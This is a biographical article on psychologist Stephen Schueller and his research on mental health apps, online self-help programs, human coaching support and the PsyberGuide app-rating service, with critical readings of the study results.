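# Stephen Schueller: clinical psychologist and digital mental health researcher

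## How did Schueller come to study mental health technology?

Stephen Schueller is a clinical psychologist and a professor of psychological science and informatics at the University of California, Irvine. He studies whether websites, phone apps and chatbots can help people with their mental health, and what it takes for clinics and the public to adopt the ones that work.

This work aims to help the many people with a mental health disorder who get no treatment. Therapists are scarce in many places and expensive in most, and some people would rather not tell a stranger that they are unwell. Training more therapists helps only slowly, because an hour of therapy serves one patient or one group and can't be reused. *From Online Randomized Controlled Trials to Participant Preference Studies* (Muñoz, Aguilera and colleagues, 2012), which Schueller co-wrote, calls such treatments "consumable" and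 puts nicotine patches in the same class. A self-help website costs money to build and host, but once several thousand people have used it, the cost of serving one more is close to zero.

An internet intervention is a structured psychological program that people work through online, with or without a human helper. It might consist of eight lessons on how thoughts and activities affect mood, with a diary to fill in and email reminders to come back. Schueller, Leykin and colleagues (2013), in *Selection of intervention components in an Internet stop smoking participant preference trial*, describe a trade-off between guided and automated programs. Therapist-guided programs can work as well as face-to-face treatment at a lower cost, but they still take up a professional's time. Fully automated programs may help each user less, but they can reach people who have no other help. Almost all of Schueller's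 early work was on automated programs.

### Positive psychology at Penn

Schueller earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at the University of California, Riverside, and then trained in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, where, according to the World Congress on Positive Psychology's *Stephen M. Schueller* (2019), he received his doctorate in 2011. His dissertation record lists three advisors: Martin Seligman, Robert DeRubeis and Michael Kahana. Seligman is a founder of positive psychology, the study of well-being and of exercises meant to increase it, rather than of the treatment of disorder. Seligman's website shared its name with his 2002 book *Authentic Happiness* and offered free questionnaires to anyone, which made it a very large source of research participants.

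Schueller and Seligman (2010), in *Pursuit of pleasure, engagement, and meaning*, analyzed answers from 13,565 people who visited the site between October 2005 and October 2008. Seligman had proposed three routes to well-being: pleasure, engagement (absorption in an activity) and meaning (a sense of purpose, often from serving something beyond oneself). Visitors rated how far each route described them on an 18-item scale and completed other questionnaires on happiness, life satisfaction and mood. People who scored high on any of the three routes tended to be happier, though the link was weaker for pleasure. Schueller and Seligman also used education and occupation as rough objective signs of well-being, and found that engagement and meaning were associated with higher attainment, while pleasure was associated with lower attainment. They describe the results as "merely correlational", and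 a professional job may supply engagement and meaning rather than result from them.

By this time psychologists had tested a number of short exercises for raising well-being, mostly one at a time, and reported how much each helped on average. Those averages were of limited use to someone choosing an exercise. For his doctorate, Schueller studied which exercises suit which person and what that person should try next. In *Stephen Schueller, PhD*, Northwestern University's continuing-education program, NU Learning for Life, lists "individualized intervention sequences" among his topics at Penn. He has kept to the idea since. When he joined a National Academies forum on children's well-being, he told UCI School of Social Ecology, in *Schueller selected to shape future of youth mental health*, "There is no one-size-fits-all solution."

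### The online trial of 2007–2008

In *Disseminating Self-Help* (2012), Schueller and Acacia Parks, a psychologist at Hiram College, wanted to see whether the exercises in positive psychotherapy would still work when an automated website delivered them. Seligman and co-workers had built this treatment from individual exercises. In its group form, a clinician ran six weekly sessions for mildly to moderately depressed students, who improved more than students who only completed assessments. Schueller and Parks also wanted to know how many exercises to give. They predicted that people who received more would benefit more, since an earlier meta-analysis had found larger effects for packages of techniques than for single ones.

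They ran a randomized controlled trial, in which random assignment lets researchers attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. Between February 2007 and November 2008, 1,364 people consented to take part after following a link on the Authentic Happiness site or a related university page. About three-quarters were women, the average age was 42, and 77% had at least a bachelor's degree. A quarter earned more than $99,000 a year. The researchers randomly assigned 326 people to receive two exercises, 364 to receive four, 319 to receive six, and 355 to a control group that only filled in questionnaires. Those in the exercise groups received one exercise a week, always in the same order.

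| Week | Exercise | What the participant does | Groups that received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three good things | Writes down each day three things that went well, and why | 2, 4 and 6 exercises |
| 2 | Strengths | Takes a questionnaire on strengths of character and uses one of the top five each day | 2, 4 and 6 exercises |
| 3 | Gratitude visit | Writes a letter of thanks and reads it aloud to the person | 4 and 6 exercises |
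| 4 | Savoring | Concentrates on a positive experience two or three times a day | 4 and 6 exercises |
| 5 | Active-constructive responding | Responds to other people's good news by drawing out the conversation | 6 exercises |
| 6 | Life summary | Writes an account of their life as they would want their descendants to have it | 6 exercises |

Participants returned to the site every week and completed the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms. Researchers often take a score of 16 or more as a sign of significant symptoms, and the participants' average at the start was 16.9. They also rated how much they enjoyed each exercise and how often they had used it.

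By the sixth week, more than half of the 1,364 participants had dropped out, leaving 661 still answering. Dropout was 55.5% in the two-exercise group, 55.8% with four exercises and 52.7% with six, against 42.5% in the control group. Being given exercises seems to have put some people off, but being given six put off no more people than being given two. Those who stayed in the six-exercise group also practiced more, about 12 days when the days for each exercise are added up, compared with 8 in the four-exercise group and 6 in the two-exercise group.

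Depression scores fell in all four groups, including the control group. Adjusted for starting scores, the final averages were 12.3 with two exercises, 12.0 with four, 15.9 with six and 14.5 with none. The two- and four-exercise groups ended with significantly lower scores than the six-exercise group, the opposite of what Schueller and Parks had predicted. Neither group's scores were significantly lower than the control group's. Schueller and Parks write in their discussion that both groups improved significantly compared with the control group, but in their results section they describe the same difference as numerical only. If the results section is right, the trial did not establish that the exercises work better than filling in a weekly questionnaire.

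Schueller and Parks suggest that people given six exercises did worse than those given four because they spread their time too thinly to benefit from any one technique. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. Both groups practiced for about two days per exercise, yet the four-exercise group had the best final scores and the six-exercise group had the worst. The number of days that people practiced also didn't predict how much their symptoms changed. The last two exercises, active-constructive responding and the life summary, may simply have been less helpful, but this can't be checked because the order was fixed and nobody received either one without the first four.

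Schueller and Parks analyzed only the people who completed both the first and the last assessment. Random assignment had made the four groups comparable at the start, but unequal dropout may have changed that, and the people who left the exercise groups could have been those who weren't benefiting. The trial also ended at six weeks, and its participants were mostly well-off, educated visitors to a website about happiness. Schueller and Parks drew practical advice from the finding, "do not overwhelm the participants", on the condition that others replicate it first.

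### Matching exercises to people

Schueller took up the other part of the question, which exercises to give, in his dissertation, *Creating a Recommendation Framework for Positive Psychology Exercises* (2011). In the subtitle he called his approach "the Netflix model", after the film service that suggests what to watch based on what a customer has liked. In the first study, 792 people received up to six exercises, the same six as in the online trial, and rated them. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, Schueller grouped the exercises into three pairs: savoring with active-constructive responding, three good things with the life summary, and the gratitude visit with strengths. People were more likely to complete the exercises they preferred.

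He then built a matching rule from these pairs and tried it on 127 undergraduates over four weeks. Each student did one randomly chosen exercise for a week and rated it. Students in one group then received a second exercise that the rule picked for them, while students in the other received one that it would not have picked. *To each his own well-being boosting intervention* (2011) reported mixed results. Students who received a matched exercise liked it significantly more. Their gains in well-being were slightly larger, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they were no more likely to keep the exercise up. A study of 127 students could have missed a modest benefit. On the other hand, the comparison favored the rule, because a deliberately unmatched exercise should be easier to beat than one drawn at random from the remaining exercises.

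Personality was another possible basis for matching. Exaly's list of his publications, *Stephen M Schueller* (2024), includes a 2012 article whose title reports that extraverted and introverted people benefit from different strategies for increasing happiness.

### San Francisco

Schueller did his clinical internship and postdoctoral fellowship at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Child Mind Institute's *Stephen Schueller* lists his track as the "Public Service and Minority Cluster", which prepared psychologists to work with public-sector and minority patients. RANZCP's *Stephen Schueller*, a profile from the Australian and New Zealand college of psychiatrists, places the track at San Francisco General Hospital. The fellowship ran from August 2011 to August 2012, according to *Stephen Schueller* on The Org, an online directory of staff and advisors.

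At UCSF he joined the research group of Ricardo Muñoz, a psychologist who had been running trials on preventing depression since the early 1980s. The group's stop-smoking website, in Spanish and English, included an eight-lesson course in managing mood, because earlier trials had found that smokers who learned to handle low mood were more likely to quit. The group had finished recruiting for the studies described here before Schueller's fellowship began, so he presumably worked on the analysis.

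For several years the site had randomly assigned smokers to one of four versions. When that trial ended, the group kept the site open and let any adult choose from nine components, including a quitting guide, a cigarette counter, a guide to nicotine replacement, a bulletin board and the mood course. This raised the question of whether people can pick what suits them without help, which was close to Schueller's doctoral question but without the recommendation rule.

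In one year 94,158 people visited, and 7,763 of them, from 124 countries, completed the first survey. A third of those who completed it ticked all nine boxes, but Schueller and colleagues found that some of the choices matched people's needs. Among people who screened positive for current depression, 82.1% chose the mood course, compared with 75.2% of the others, and heavier smokers were more likely to choose the cigarette counter and the nicotine guide. Depressed smokers who took the mood course were also more likely to report a smoke-free week at some point in the following year (37.2% against 22.2%). There was no such advantage for the counter or the nicotine guide.

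Participants chose their own components, so the depressed smokers who chose the mood course may have differed from those who did not, for instance in how determined they were to quit. General enthusiasm is not an obvious explanation, though, since people who picked more components were less likely to quit. Missing data are a larger worry, because only 36.7% of participants answered any follow-up survey. Muñoz and colleagues report a twelve-month quit rate of 45.4% among smokers who responded, which falls to 6.1% if everyone who did not respond is counted as still smoking. The site's low cost is a stronger argument for it than either quit rate. Running it cost about $50,000 a year, while nicotine patches for the 9,173 people who signed the consent form would have cost about $2 million.

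In *A Mood Management Intervention in an Internet Stop Smoking Randomized Controlled Trial*, Schueller, Pérez-Stable and Muñoz (2013) tested whether the mood course in the earlier, randomized version of the site also prevented depression. Among the 14,483 smokers who were not in a major depressive episode when they signed up, they compared those who were given the course with those who were not. Over the next year, the course made no difference overall. But among smokers at high risk, meaning those with a past episode or raised symptoms at the start, more of those given the course reported a new episode (32.8%, against 26.6% of those not given it). At low risk, the figures were 11.6% and 10.8%, a gap that could easily be chance.

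Schueller, Pérez-Stable and Muñoz had not expected this result and looked for other explanations. Follow-up was poor in most of the sample, so they separately analyzed an early group of 866 people whom staff had telephoned, 83% of whom answered at least once. The difference was similar in size but not statistically significant in so small a group. High-risk smokers who went further through the lessons reported more episodes, and this was not because they had been more depressed at the start. They might still have turned to the lessons as their mood got worse during the year, which a check on starting scores cannot rule out. The measure was also a self-report questionnaire, and a course that teaches people to recognize the symptoms of depression may lead them to report more symptoms without making them more depressed.

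The authors thought the harm, if real, might have come from drawing people's attention to their mood when they had come to the site for something else. The site had already told high-risk smokers that their mood scores were worse than average, and the course may have given them more reason to dwell on it. In the later study, depressed smokers who chose the same course themselves showed no such effect. The authors also wondered whether the self-help format, which included no human support, was at fault. Human support became one of Schueller's main subjects at Northwestern University, where he took a post in September 2012.

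## What did he work on at Northwestern?

At Northwestern, Schueller was an assistant professor of preventive medicine in the medical school and a member of its Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies. He arrived in September 2012. In March 2017, while he was still there, One Mind (2017), a nonprofit that funds brain research, announced that he would also run its app guide, PsyberGuide. David Mohr, a professor of preventive medicine, founded the center in 2011, and by 2017 it had supported more than 65 grants and projects.

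"Behavioral intervention technology" is the group's term for any website, app, sensor or similar tool that helps people change behavior related to their health or mental health. Mohr led most of the projects Schueller worked on, and the two wrote many papers together. Mohr and Konrad Kording ran the center's research on phone sensors, and Schueller co-authored several papers from it with Sohrab Saeb, the first author. They studied whether a phone's location data track the severity of its owner's depression, and whether a phone can detect sleep. According to the Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies' *Completed Projects*, sensor data can help identify people who may be at greater risk of depression.

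### Testing software that keeps changing

A randomized trial normally tests a fixed treatment. That works for a drug, because the pill that patients take in the trial is the pill that pharmacies will sell. An app changes every few months. By the time researchers have recruited enough people, followed them and published, phones have new operating systems, users expect new features, and the version in the trial may no longer exist. *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013), which Schueller wrote with Mohr and others, proposed evaluating apps for as long as people use them. A health system or an app marketplace would offer several apps for the same problem, or several versions of one app, and then proceed roughly like this:

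1. Decide which products may enter and which outcome to judge them on, such as a depression score.
2. Assign each new user to one of the products.
3. Collect outcomes from all users as a routine part of using the product.
4. Compare the products as the data come in, and remove any that meets a set criterion for being inferior.
5. Let new products and new versions enter at any time.

The scheme combines testing a treatment before release with watching for problems afterward, which medicine usually keeps separate. But unless the comparison includes a treatment already known to work, or no treatment, an app could outperform its competitors and still be useless. Checking the data repeatedly also raises the chance of dropping a good app after a run of bad luck. *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science* (2016) notes that ethics boards may require researchers to finalize the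 product by the time participants give consent, which would rule the method out.

In *Trials of Intervention Principles*, Mohr, Schueller and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to keep the ordinary two-group trial. They were concerned about defects as well as delay. Suppose that two months into a trial, the researchers discover that users can't find the mood diary. They can leave the fault in and test a product they know is bad, fix it without saying so and mislead other researchers, or fix it and report the change, which raises the question of what the trial tested.

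Mohr and colleagues proposed that the trial should test the principle behind the app. Before it starts, the researchers write down the strategies the app uses, the features that deliver them and the aim. Everything in this statement has to stay the same, but the researchers may change the rest if they record what they did and why. In their example, the statement for MyFitnessPal, a diet and exercise app, might list goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, delivered through a food log, as a way to lose weight. Adding a barcode scanner would make the log easier to fill in without changing the principle. Adding a social network would be riskier, since people might then lose weight because their friends are watching.

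Researchers have to judge how much to put in the statement. If it covers every feature, they are testing a fixed product again, and if it mentions no features, they are no longer testing a technology. The final result averages over all the versions, good and bad, so Mohr and colleagues recommend checking whether each change had its intended effect. They also suggest hiding the comparison group's data from the people making changes, who could otherwise steer the app toward a favorable result.

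### What a human helper is for

Many people abandon self-help programs. A review of web treatments used without human support found a median completion rate of 56%, and completion is lower when anyone can sign up outside a trial. The center first explained this in terms of motivation. In *Supportive Accountability*, Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman (2011) argued that people persist when they have to account for their progress to a coach they see as trustworthy, kind and expert, and when they have helped set the expectations.

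Encouragement won't help someone whose password doesn't work, though, or someone with insomnia who was sent lessons on social anxiety. *Integrating Human Support Into Behavioral Intervention Technologies* (Schueller, Tomasino and Mohr, 2017) sets out a broader account, the efficiency model of support. Kathryn Tomasino, a colleague in Mohr's department, also worked on the center's coaching protocols. Under the model, a helper should step in when a program fails its user in any of five ways. The right-hand column gives examples of what the helper might do.

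| Failure | What goes wrong | What a helper might do |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | The person has trouble getting the program to work | Give technical help |
| Engagement | The person could use the program but doesn't | Send a reminder or agree on a time |
| Fit | The content doesn't match the person's problem | Suggest a different lesson |
| Knowledge | The person does the exercise incorrectly | Go through an example together |
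| Implementation | The person can do the exercise but doesn't use it in daily life | Plan when to try it |

*Cultural Responsivity in Technology-Enabled Services* (2023) points out that usability failures should be fixed in the program, while the other four kinds are better handled in conversation with a helper. It presumably makes more sense to repair a confusing screen once than to pay coaches to explain it to every user.

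In the model, efficiency is the benefit people get divided by the resources used to support them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app alone lowers depression scores by 3 points on average. In one service, a coach phones every user for half an hour a week over eight weeks, or four hours per user. This brings the improvement to 6 points, so each hour adds 0.75 points. A second service sends text messages only to users who seem to be stuck. It takes an average of one hour per user and brings the improvement to 5 points, so each hour adds 2 points. With 400 hours of support available, the first service reaches 100 people and produces 300 extra points in total, while the second reaches 400 people and produces 800.

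The illustration includes only the improvement beyond what the app achieves alone. If it included all the improvement, an app with no helper would look infinitely efficient. Each user of the second service also benefits a little less than each user of the first, and the ratio doesn't show whether that is acceptable.

### Coaching in practice

The center applied the model to IntelliCare, a suite of small apps for depression and anxiety. Each app teaches one skill, and most take under 30 seconds to use. A hub app recommends new ones every week, and users keep those they find helpful. This resembles the recommendation scheme in Schueller's dissertation, though he was now one of a large team. Emily Lattie led a study of how the public took up the apps, and Ken Cheung of Columbia University led an evaluation of the recommendations.

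*Application of the Efficiency Model of Human Support* (Lattie, Tomasino and Mohr, 2017) describes an eight-week trial in which all 99 participants had a coach. Coaching began with a half-hour phone call, followed by about two text messages a week. At first the coaches encouraged people to use the suite of apps but avoided recommending particular ones. About a third of the way through, interviews showed that several participants didn't know what the coach was for, so the team had coaches recommend apps directly and offer a second call of 10 to 15 minutes.

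The 65 of 99 participants coached under the new protocol described their coaching more clearly and scored higher on a measure of agreement with the coach about goals (16.5 against 13.0). They didn't use the apps more than the first 34 had, and their symptoms didn't improve more. Average scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, fell from 12.5 to 6.5 under the old protocol and from 12.6 to 6.4 under the new one. Judged by the efficiency ratio, the extra coaching time added no benefit. Lattie and colleagues accept this on economic grounds but argue that a patient's comfort with a provider has value in itself. The trial compared earlier participants with later ones, who may have differed in other ways, and since everyone had a coach, it can't show whether coaching helps at all.

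Schueller co-wrote a 2019 paper on a randomized trial of stepped care, and the trial is better evidence that a service can save professional time. Patients started on ThinkFeelDo, a website with a coach available by message, and only those who didn't improve enough moved on to therapy by telephone. Stepped care cost about half as much as giving everyone telephone therapy and was no less effective.

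### Peers instead of coaches

Robert Morris and Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab tried using peers as a cheaper source of human support. Their website, Panoply, taught cognitive reappraisal, a skill from cognitive behavioral therapy in which people reinterpret a distressing situation to change how it feels. Morris, Schueller and Picard reported a randomized trial of the site in *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* (2015).

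A Panoply user wrote up to 500 characters about a stressful situation and the negative thoughts that came with it. Workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, screened the post for abuse, irrelevance and mentions of self-harm. The site then sent it to respondents who had taken a three-to-five-minute lesson in offering sympathy, spotting distorted thinking or suggesting a more positive way to see the situation. Other workers vetted the replies. The median response time was nine minutes. Users had to write their own reinterpretation before they could read other people's, and they could practice further by answering others' posts.

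Participants in the comparison group used a website that looked the same, where they described stressful situations in the same way but got no replies. Such writing can reduce depressive symptoms, so this was a harder test for Panoply than a waiting list. The researchers advertised a stress-reduction app to people aged 18 to 35 and asked both groups to use their assigned site for at least 25 minutes a week for three weeks. Of the 217 people who opened an account, 166 completed the final questionnaires, 84 in the Panoply group and 82 in the writing group.

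Average depression scores on the CES-D fell from 19.4 to 15.8 with Panoply and from 18.6 to 16.3 with writing. After adjustment for starting scores, the groups differed by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. Panoply users reported using reappraisal more, but the depression result doesn't support Morris and colleagues' statement that they "received greater clinical benefits" overall.

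Their case for Panoply rests largely on subgroups. Panoply's benefit relative to writing was about 5.5 points greater for the 91 participants who began with high depression scores than for the others. But if the average difference was only one point, the others probably did better with writing, by roughly two points. People who seldom used reappraisal at the start also gained more from Panoply. These findings are plausible, since a site that teaches a skill should help those who lack it, but they come from small groups and need to be confirmed in a new trial.

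Panoply kept people's attention better than the writing task did. Its users averaged 21 visits of about nine minutes each, or roughly 195 minutes in total, while the writing group averaged 10 visits of about three minutes. The writing group spent only about half an hour on a task meant to take 75 minutes. Any advantage of Panoply might therefore be due as much to the extra time people spent on it as to reappraisal. Morris and colleagues found that people whose reappraisal improved also became less depressed, but they measured both changes over the same three weeks, so it isn't clear which came first.

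The sample was mostly young, female and educated, and there was no follow-up after the third week. Many of the "peers" were paid workers, because the site didn't yet have enough users to answer every post quickly. Paying them cost about $1.04 per user per week. Morris and colleagues thought a larger community could eliminate that cost, though the trial couldn't test whether volunteers would reply as fast or as well. Schueller returned to automated emotional support in a 2018 study of a conversational agent.

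### Later evidence on human support

During these years Mohr sometimes argued very strongly for human support. Comstock, in *For mental health apps, human touch is key component*, reports a 2016 talk in which Mohr said of giving a depressed person an app or website, "it's not going to help, they're not going to use it." Later evidence favors the weaker claim that programs have some effect without human support but a larger one with it. *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) cites a meta-analysis of 66 comparisons in which programs with human support had twice the effect of programs without it.

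Even the weaker claim is not settled. *Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions* (2025) notes that some reviews find better engagement and outcomes with support, while others are less conclusive. It also notes that support always adds cost and makes a program harder to expand. Schueller still held the weaker claim in 2024. The announcement of his talk that February describes digital programs as effective, and those with some human support as the most effective.

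Another response to dropout is to make the program so short that people have little time to quit. In *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025), 7,338 of 7,505 participants finished the first session. However, the researchers recruited them through online research platforms, where people may be more likely to finish a task than someone who downloads an app when they feel low.

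## What has he done at UC Irvine, and what was One Mind PsyberGuide?

Schueller joined the University of California, Irvine, in the fall of 2018 as an assistant professor of psychological science. *Five new faculty join the School of Social Ecology*, from UCI's School of Social Ecology, mentions the fall quarter but not the year. His papers point to 2018, since one from June of that year lists only a Northwestern address for him and one from that December lists both universities. In *New faculty*, a statement for the school, he wrote that nearly a third of US counties had no licensed mental health professional, and that most of his research came down to the question "How do we get people what they need?"

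His job titles since then are confusing because his department has changed its name twice. Psychology and Social Behavior became Psychological Science on July 1 of 2018 or an earlier year, since the December 2018 paper uses the new name, although a 2019 conference biography still used the old one. In July 2025 the department became Psychology, a name the chair expected to help recruit students, as quoted in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Department changes name to Psychology*. Schueller's faculty page now lists him as a professor of psychology with a courtesy appointment, an affiliation with a second department, in informatics. He became an associate professor between 2019 and 2022, and a full professor in 2023 or later.

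### How PsyberGuide rated apps

Schueller brought PsyberGuide with him to Irvine. It began in 2013 as a One Mind-funded website that reviewed mental health software for the public. Michael Knable was its first executive director. When Schueller took over in March 2017, Knable stayed on as chair of the scientific advisory board, according to One Mind, and Northwestern became a partner. After the move, staff worked from both Irvine and Northwestern.

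Searching an app store for "depression" brings up a long list of apps, most rated four and a half stars or more. In Lawrence Rubin's 2022 interview, *Stephen Schueller on the Power and Promise of Mental Health Apps*, Schueller said that people learn little from such scores about how the apps differ or which have evidence behind them. He compared PsyberGuide to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests household products. Kwok, Freedman and colleagues (2024) used the site to pick apps for a study, and their paper, *The SoCAP (Social Communication, Affiliation, and Presence) Taxonomy of Social Features*, describes the site's three ratings.

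| Rating | What the raters considered | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the app has a stated goal, research behind it and input from clinicians | 1 to 5 |
| User experience | How engaging, functional and attractive the app is | 1 to 5 |
| Transparency | What the privacy policy says about collecting and storing data | Acceptable, questionable or unacceptable |

For some apps, the site also included a short review by a professional who had used the app and could suggest how to fit it into treatment. These reviews were among the most popular parts of the site.

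Credibility was hard to score because few apps have trials of their own. Schueller estimated that 1 to 3% had any direct evidence. He argued that indirect evidence should also count, but carry less weight. Cognitive behavioral therapy for depression works in person, in groups, over video and in self-help books, so an app that delivers it faithfully will probably work too. In his view, a new kind of treatment that only the technology makes possible needs much stronger evidence of its own.

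The argument depends on the app being faithful to the therapy, and many aren't. Schueller's group reviewed apps that offer thought records, worksheets where therapy patients write down and examine a distressing thought. All the apps had some elements of the paper version, but very few had all of them. So a rater can't credit an app with cognitive behavioral therapy just because its description mentions it. Schueller advised therapists and consumers to check an app's contents themselves before relying on it.

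Raters based the transparency rating on an app's privacy policy and did not test the software. If a policy stated that the app encrypted its data, they accepted the claim without checking it. Schueller told Rubin that this was why the project avoided calling the rating "data security and privacy".

### Privacy policies of depression apps

In *Reviewing the data security and privacy policies of mobile apps for depression* (2019), O'Loughlin, Neary and colleagues, with Schueller as senior author, applied this kind of rating to a whole category of apps. On October 15, 2017, they searched the Apple and Google stores for "depression" and took the first 250 results from each. They kept the 116 working English-language apps for adults that offered support or treatment for depression and collected data from the user. They then answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy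 explains how the company stores and shares data, and whether users can delete what they have entered. Anything the policy didn't mention counted as a "no."

Of the 116 apps, 57 had a privacy policy, and 13 showed it to users before asking them for other information. Apps that collected names, email addresses or other identifying details were more likely to have a policy (79%) than apps that collected only things like mood ratings and journal entries (34%). Fewer than half of the policies stated that the company encrypted data on its servers. The team rated 5 apps acceptable, 32 questionable and 79 unacceptable.

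Schueller told Rubin from memory that about half the apps in the review had no policy and that half of the existing policies were unacceptable. The second figure looks too high. If all 59 apps without a policy counted as unacceptable, then only 20 of the 57 apps with a policy did, or about a third.

O'Loughlin and colleagues point out that their results may make the apps look better than they are, since a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* (2019) examined where 36 top-ranked apps for depression and quitting smoking actually sent their data. According to Scimex's *Most depression and quit smoking apps send your data to Google*, 29 of them sent data to Facebook or Google, and only 12 made that clear in a privacy policy. An "acceptable" transparency rating is therefore weak evidence that an app keeps data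 private. An "unacceptable" rating is more useful, because a company's failure to explain what it does with a diary about depression is a good reason to choose another app.

Testing software can be risky for a reviewer. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe Happtique, a company that certified health apps as private and secure. It shut down after hackers showed that several apps it had certified weren't secure.

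### How people choose an app

PsyberGuide could help only people who found it and cared about what it measured. In *Discovery of and Interest in Health Apps*, Schueller, Neary and colleagues (2018) studied how people find health apps and what they care about in them, while the team was still at Northwestern. They emailed the 5,100 members of a registry of people interested in research on technology and mental health, and 811 completed the survey between October and December 2017. About 80% of respondents were women, the average age was 36, and 58% were receiving mental health treatment. The team also ran seven focus groups with 30 people in Chicago.

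Respondents most often found apps through social media (45%), their own searches (43%) and friends or family (37%). Only a quarter had heard about apps from a medical provider. Most rated a mental health app's content (91%) and ease of use (90%) as important or very important, and smaller majorities said the same of encryption (74%), a privacy policy (71%) and direct research evidence (70%).

Their reasons for not downloading apps were different. Only 11% cited worries about privacy, and 7% cited a lack of research. Far more were unsure whether an app would work (31%) or didn't know how to find one or which to choose (27%). A guide could solve those last two problems. But most people who say they value a privacy policy apparently don't choose apps based on it. O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest one reason is that so few well-documented apps are available that it's hard to choose on that basis.

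The respondents had volunteered for a technology research registry, and fewer than one in five of its members answered, so the general public is probably less interested in apps than they were. In the focus groups, participants looked through PsyberGuide on a projector. They liked that it was a nonprofit, but they wanted easier navigation and strongly disliked the word "product," which sounded commercial. The team changed the site in response. Participants also trusted apps from universities and hospitals to be sound, though some expected them to be miserable to use.

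### Experts and users disagree

Hudson, Negbenose and colleagues, again including Schueller, tested whether PsyberGuide's raters judged apps the way users did in *Comparing Professional and Consumer Ratings of Mental Health Apps* (2022). The raters had three to four hours of training, including checks against an expert's scores. The users were 21 adults in the UK with experience of mental health problems. Each used three apps, chosen at random from 11, over three days and answered open questions about them. Two researchers coded the answers on six topics, such as appearance and data security, as positive or negative.

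In 198 of 372 comparisons (53%), the user disagreed with the professionals. Hudson and colleagues conclude that professional reviews alone aren't enough for people choosing an app. They also write that users were much less positive than the professionals. The star ratings support this, averaging 3.6 from users and 4.6 from professionals, but the coded answers show the opposite. The user was positive and the professional negative in 149 of the disagreements, and the reverse was true in 49.

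This oddity arises because the researchers counted a professional's score as negative if it was at or below the median for that topic, so many scores had to count as negative, however high they were. This also makes the 53% hard to interpret. Participants were positive in 66% of the comparisons and professionals in 40%, and two unrelated sets of ratings with those proportions would disagree about 53% of the time by chance. The professionals' ratings thus did not predict the participants' answers. The star ratings, which don't depend on the cutoff, give much the same result. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between participants and professionals was 0.11, compared with 0.57 between the two professionals.

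That suggests an expert score doesn't reliably predict whether someone will like an app. However, the study was small, and the researchers had chosen apps from the top of the store rankings and from PsyberGuide's highest credibility scores. Experts and users might agree more if the set included some terrible apps. The written comments may be more useful than the scores. Participants often complained about cost, especially features behind a paywall. PsyberGuide's written reviews often discussed cost, but its numerical ratings left it out.

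### Coverage, age and the alternatives

PsyberGuide also listed only 1 or 2% of the market. It had 207 apps when Kwok and colleagues used it, 30 of them with a full review and scores, while Schueller estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 mental health apps existed. Most people don't look past the first ten search results, though, so a guide that covered the popular apps well would still cover much of what people use.

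A bigger difficulty is that reviews go out of date. Schueller's Northwestern group had proposed evaluating apps continuously because they change every few months, and a company can rewrite its privacy policy after a rater has approved it. *A mixed methods analysis of existing assessment and evaluation tools (AETs)* cites an estimate that a clinically relevant depression app disappears from the stores every 2.9 days. It also cites a comparison in which PsyberGuide and two other rating services, ORCHA and MindTools.io, disagreed about the top apps. Services that measure different things will rank apps differently, but the disagreement makes it harder for people to choose one.

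Schueller told Rubin that PsyberGuide was a "narrowing tool" for getting from thousands of apps to a few. Since user experience is subjective, he said, people should then try three or four and keep the one that suits them. He told clinicians to try apps before recommending them too, just as he wouldn't expect them to hand out a self-help book they hadn't looked at. Trying apps is a reasonable answer to the disagreement between experts and users, but it works less well for privacy, because nobody can find out where an app sends its data by using it for a week. In 2019 he and Til Wykes, a co-author of the British comparison, published a paper, *Why reviewing apps is not enough*, which proposed principles for the app marketplaces themselves.

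For the trial stage he recommended the American Psychiatric Association's App Advisor, a list of questions that clinicians and patients answer for themselves. It doesn't score apps. The questions come in five steps: background and access, privacy and safety, clinical foundation, usability, and how well the app shares data and serves the goal of treatment. According to PsychiatryOnline, more than 9,000 people used it in the year to June 2024, and the association planned to add questions on language and culture in 2025. Because users examine the current version of the app, their answers can't go out of date the way a published review does. But every user has to do the work, which is a lot to ask of someone who is depressed and looking for help.

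MINDApps, a public database, falls between the two. Trained raters answer 105 factual questions drawn from the association's model about each app, and *Smartphone Apps for Cardiovascular and Mental Health Care* states that they update the ratings every six months. Users filter apps by what matters to them, such as cost, and there is no overall score. Hudson and colleagues like this approach but think the number of filters could be a burden.

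### The end of PsyberGuide

One Mind now lists PsyberGuide among its past programs. The page is dated March 2020 (One Mind, 2020), but the project can't have ended then, because Schueller was still describing its work in the present tense to Rubin in 2022. The page's text also describes the project as active, so the heading above it is presumably newer.

The latest dated biography that calls him executive director is from 2023, by the conference organizer Behavioral Health Tech. Kwok and colleagues described the site as still running in September 2024, although they may have used it well before they published. The Society for Digital Mental Health's older profile of him, *Bio*, calls him an associate professor and PsyberGuide's executive director, while its current *Executive Team* page calls him a professor and doesn't mention the project. His directorship therefore probably ended in 2023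 or later, but neither One Mind nor any of these biographies gives a date or a reason.

### From rating tools to getting them used

At Irvine, Schueller directs the Technology and Mental Health Lab, or TEAM Lab. While he was an assistant professor, UCI News reported that the National Institute of Mental Health had awarded him $680,000 over three years to build and test a crowdsourced platform for anxiety and depression. The idea resembles Panoply, the peer-support site he helped test at Northwestern. He told Rubin that he was especially interested in using technology to help people without professional training, such as certified peer supporters, deliver evidence-based methods.

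His group has also studied automated text messages. People sometimes wrote back to say thank you, and when the researchers reminded them that nobody was reading the replies, some said they had felt obliged to respond. Schueller took this as a sign that people can form a kind of relationship with a program, though not the same kind as with a therapist.

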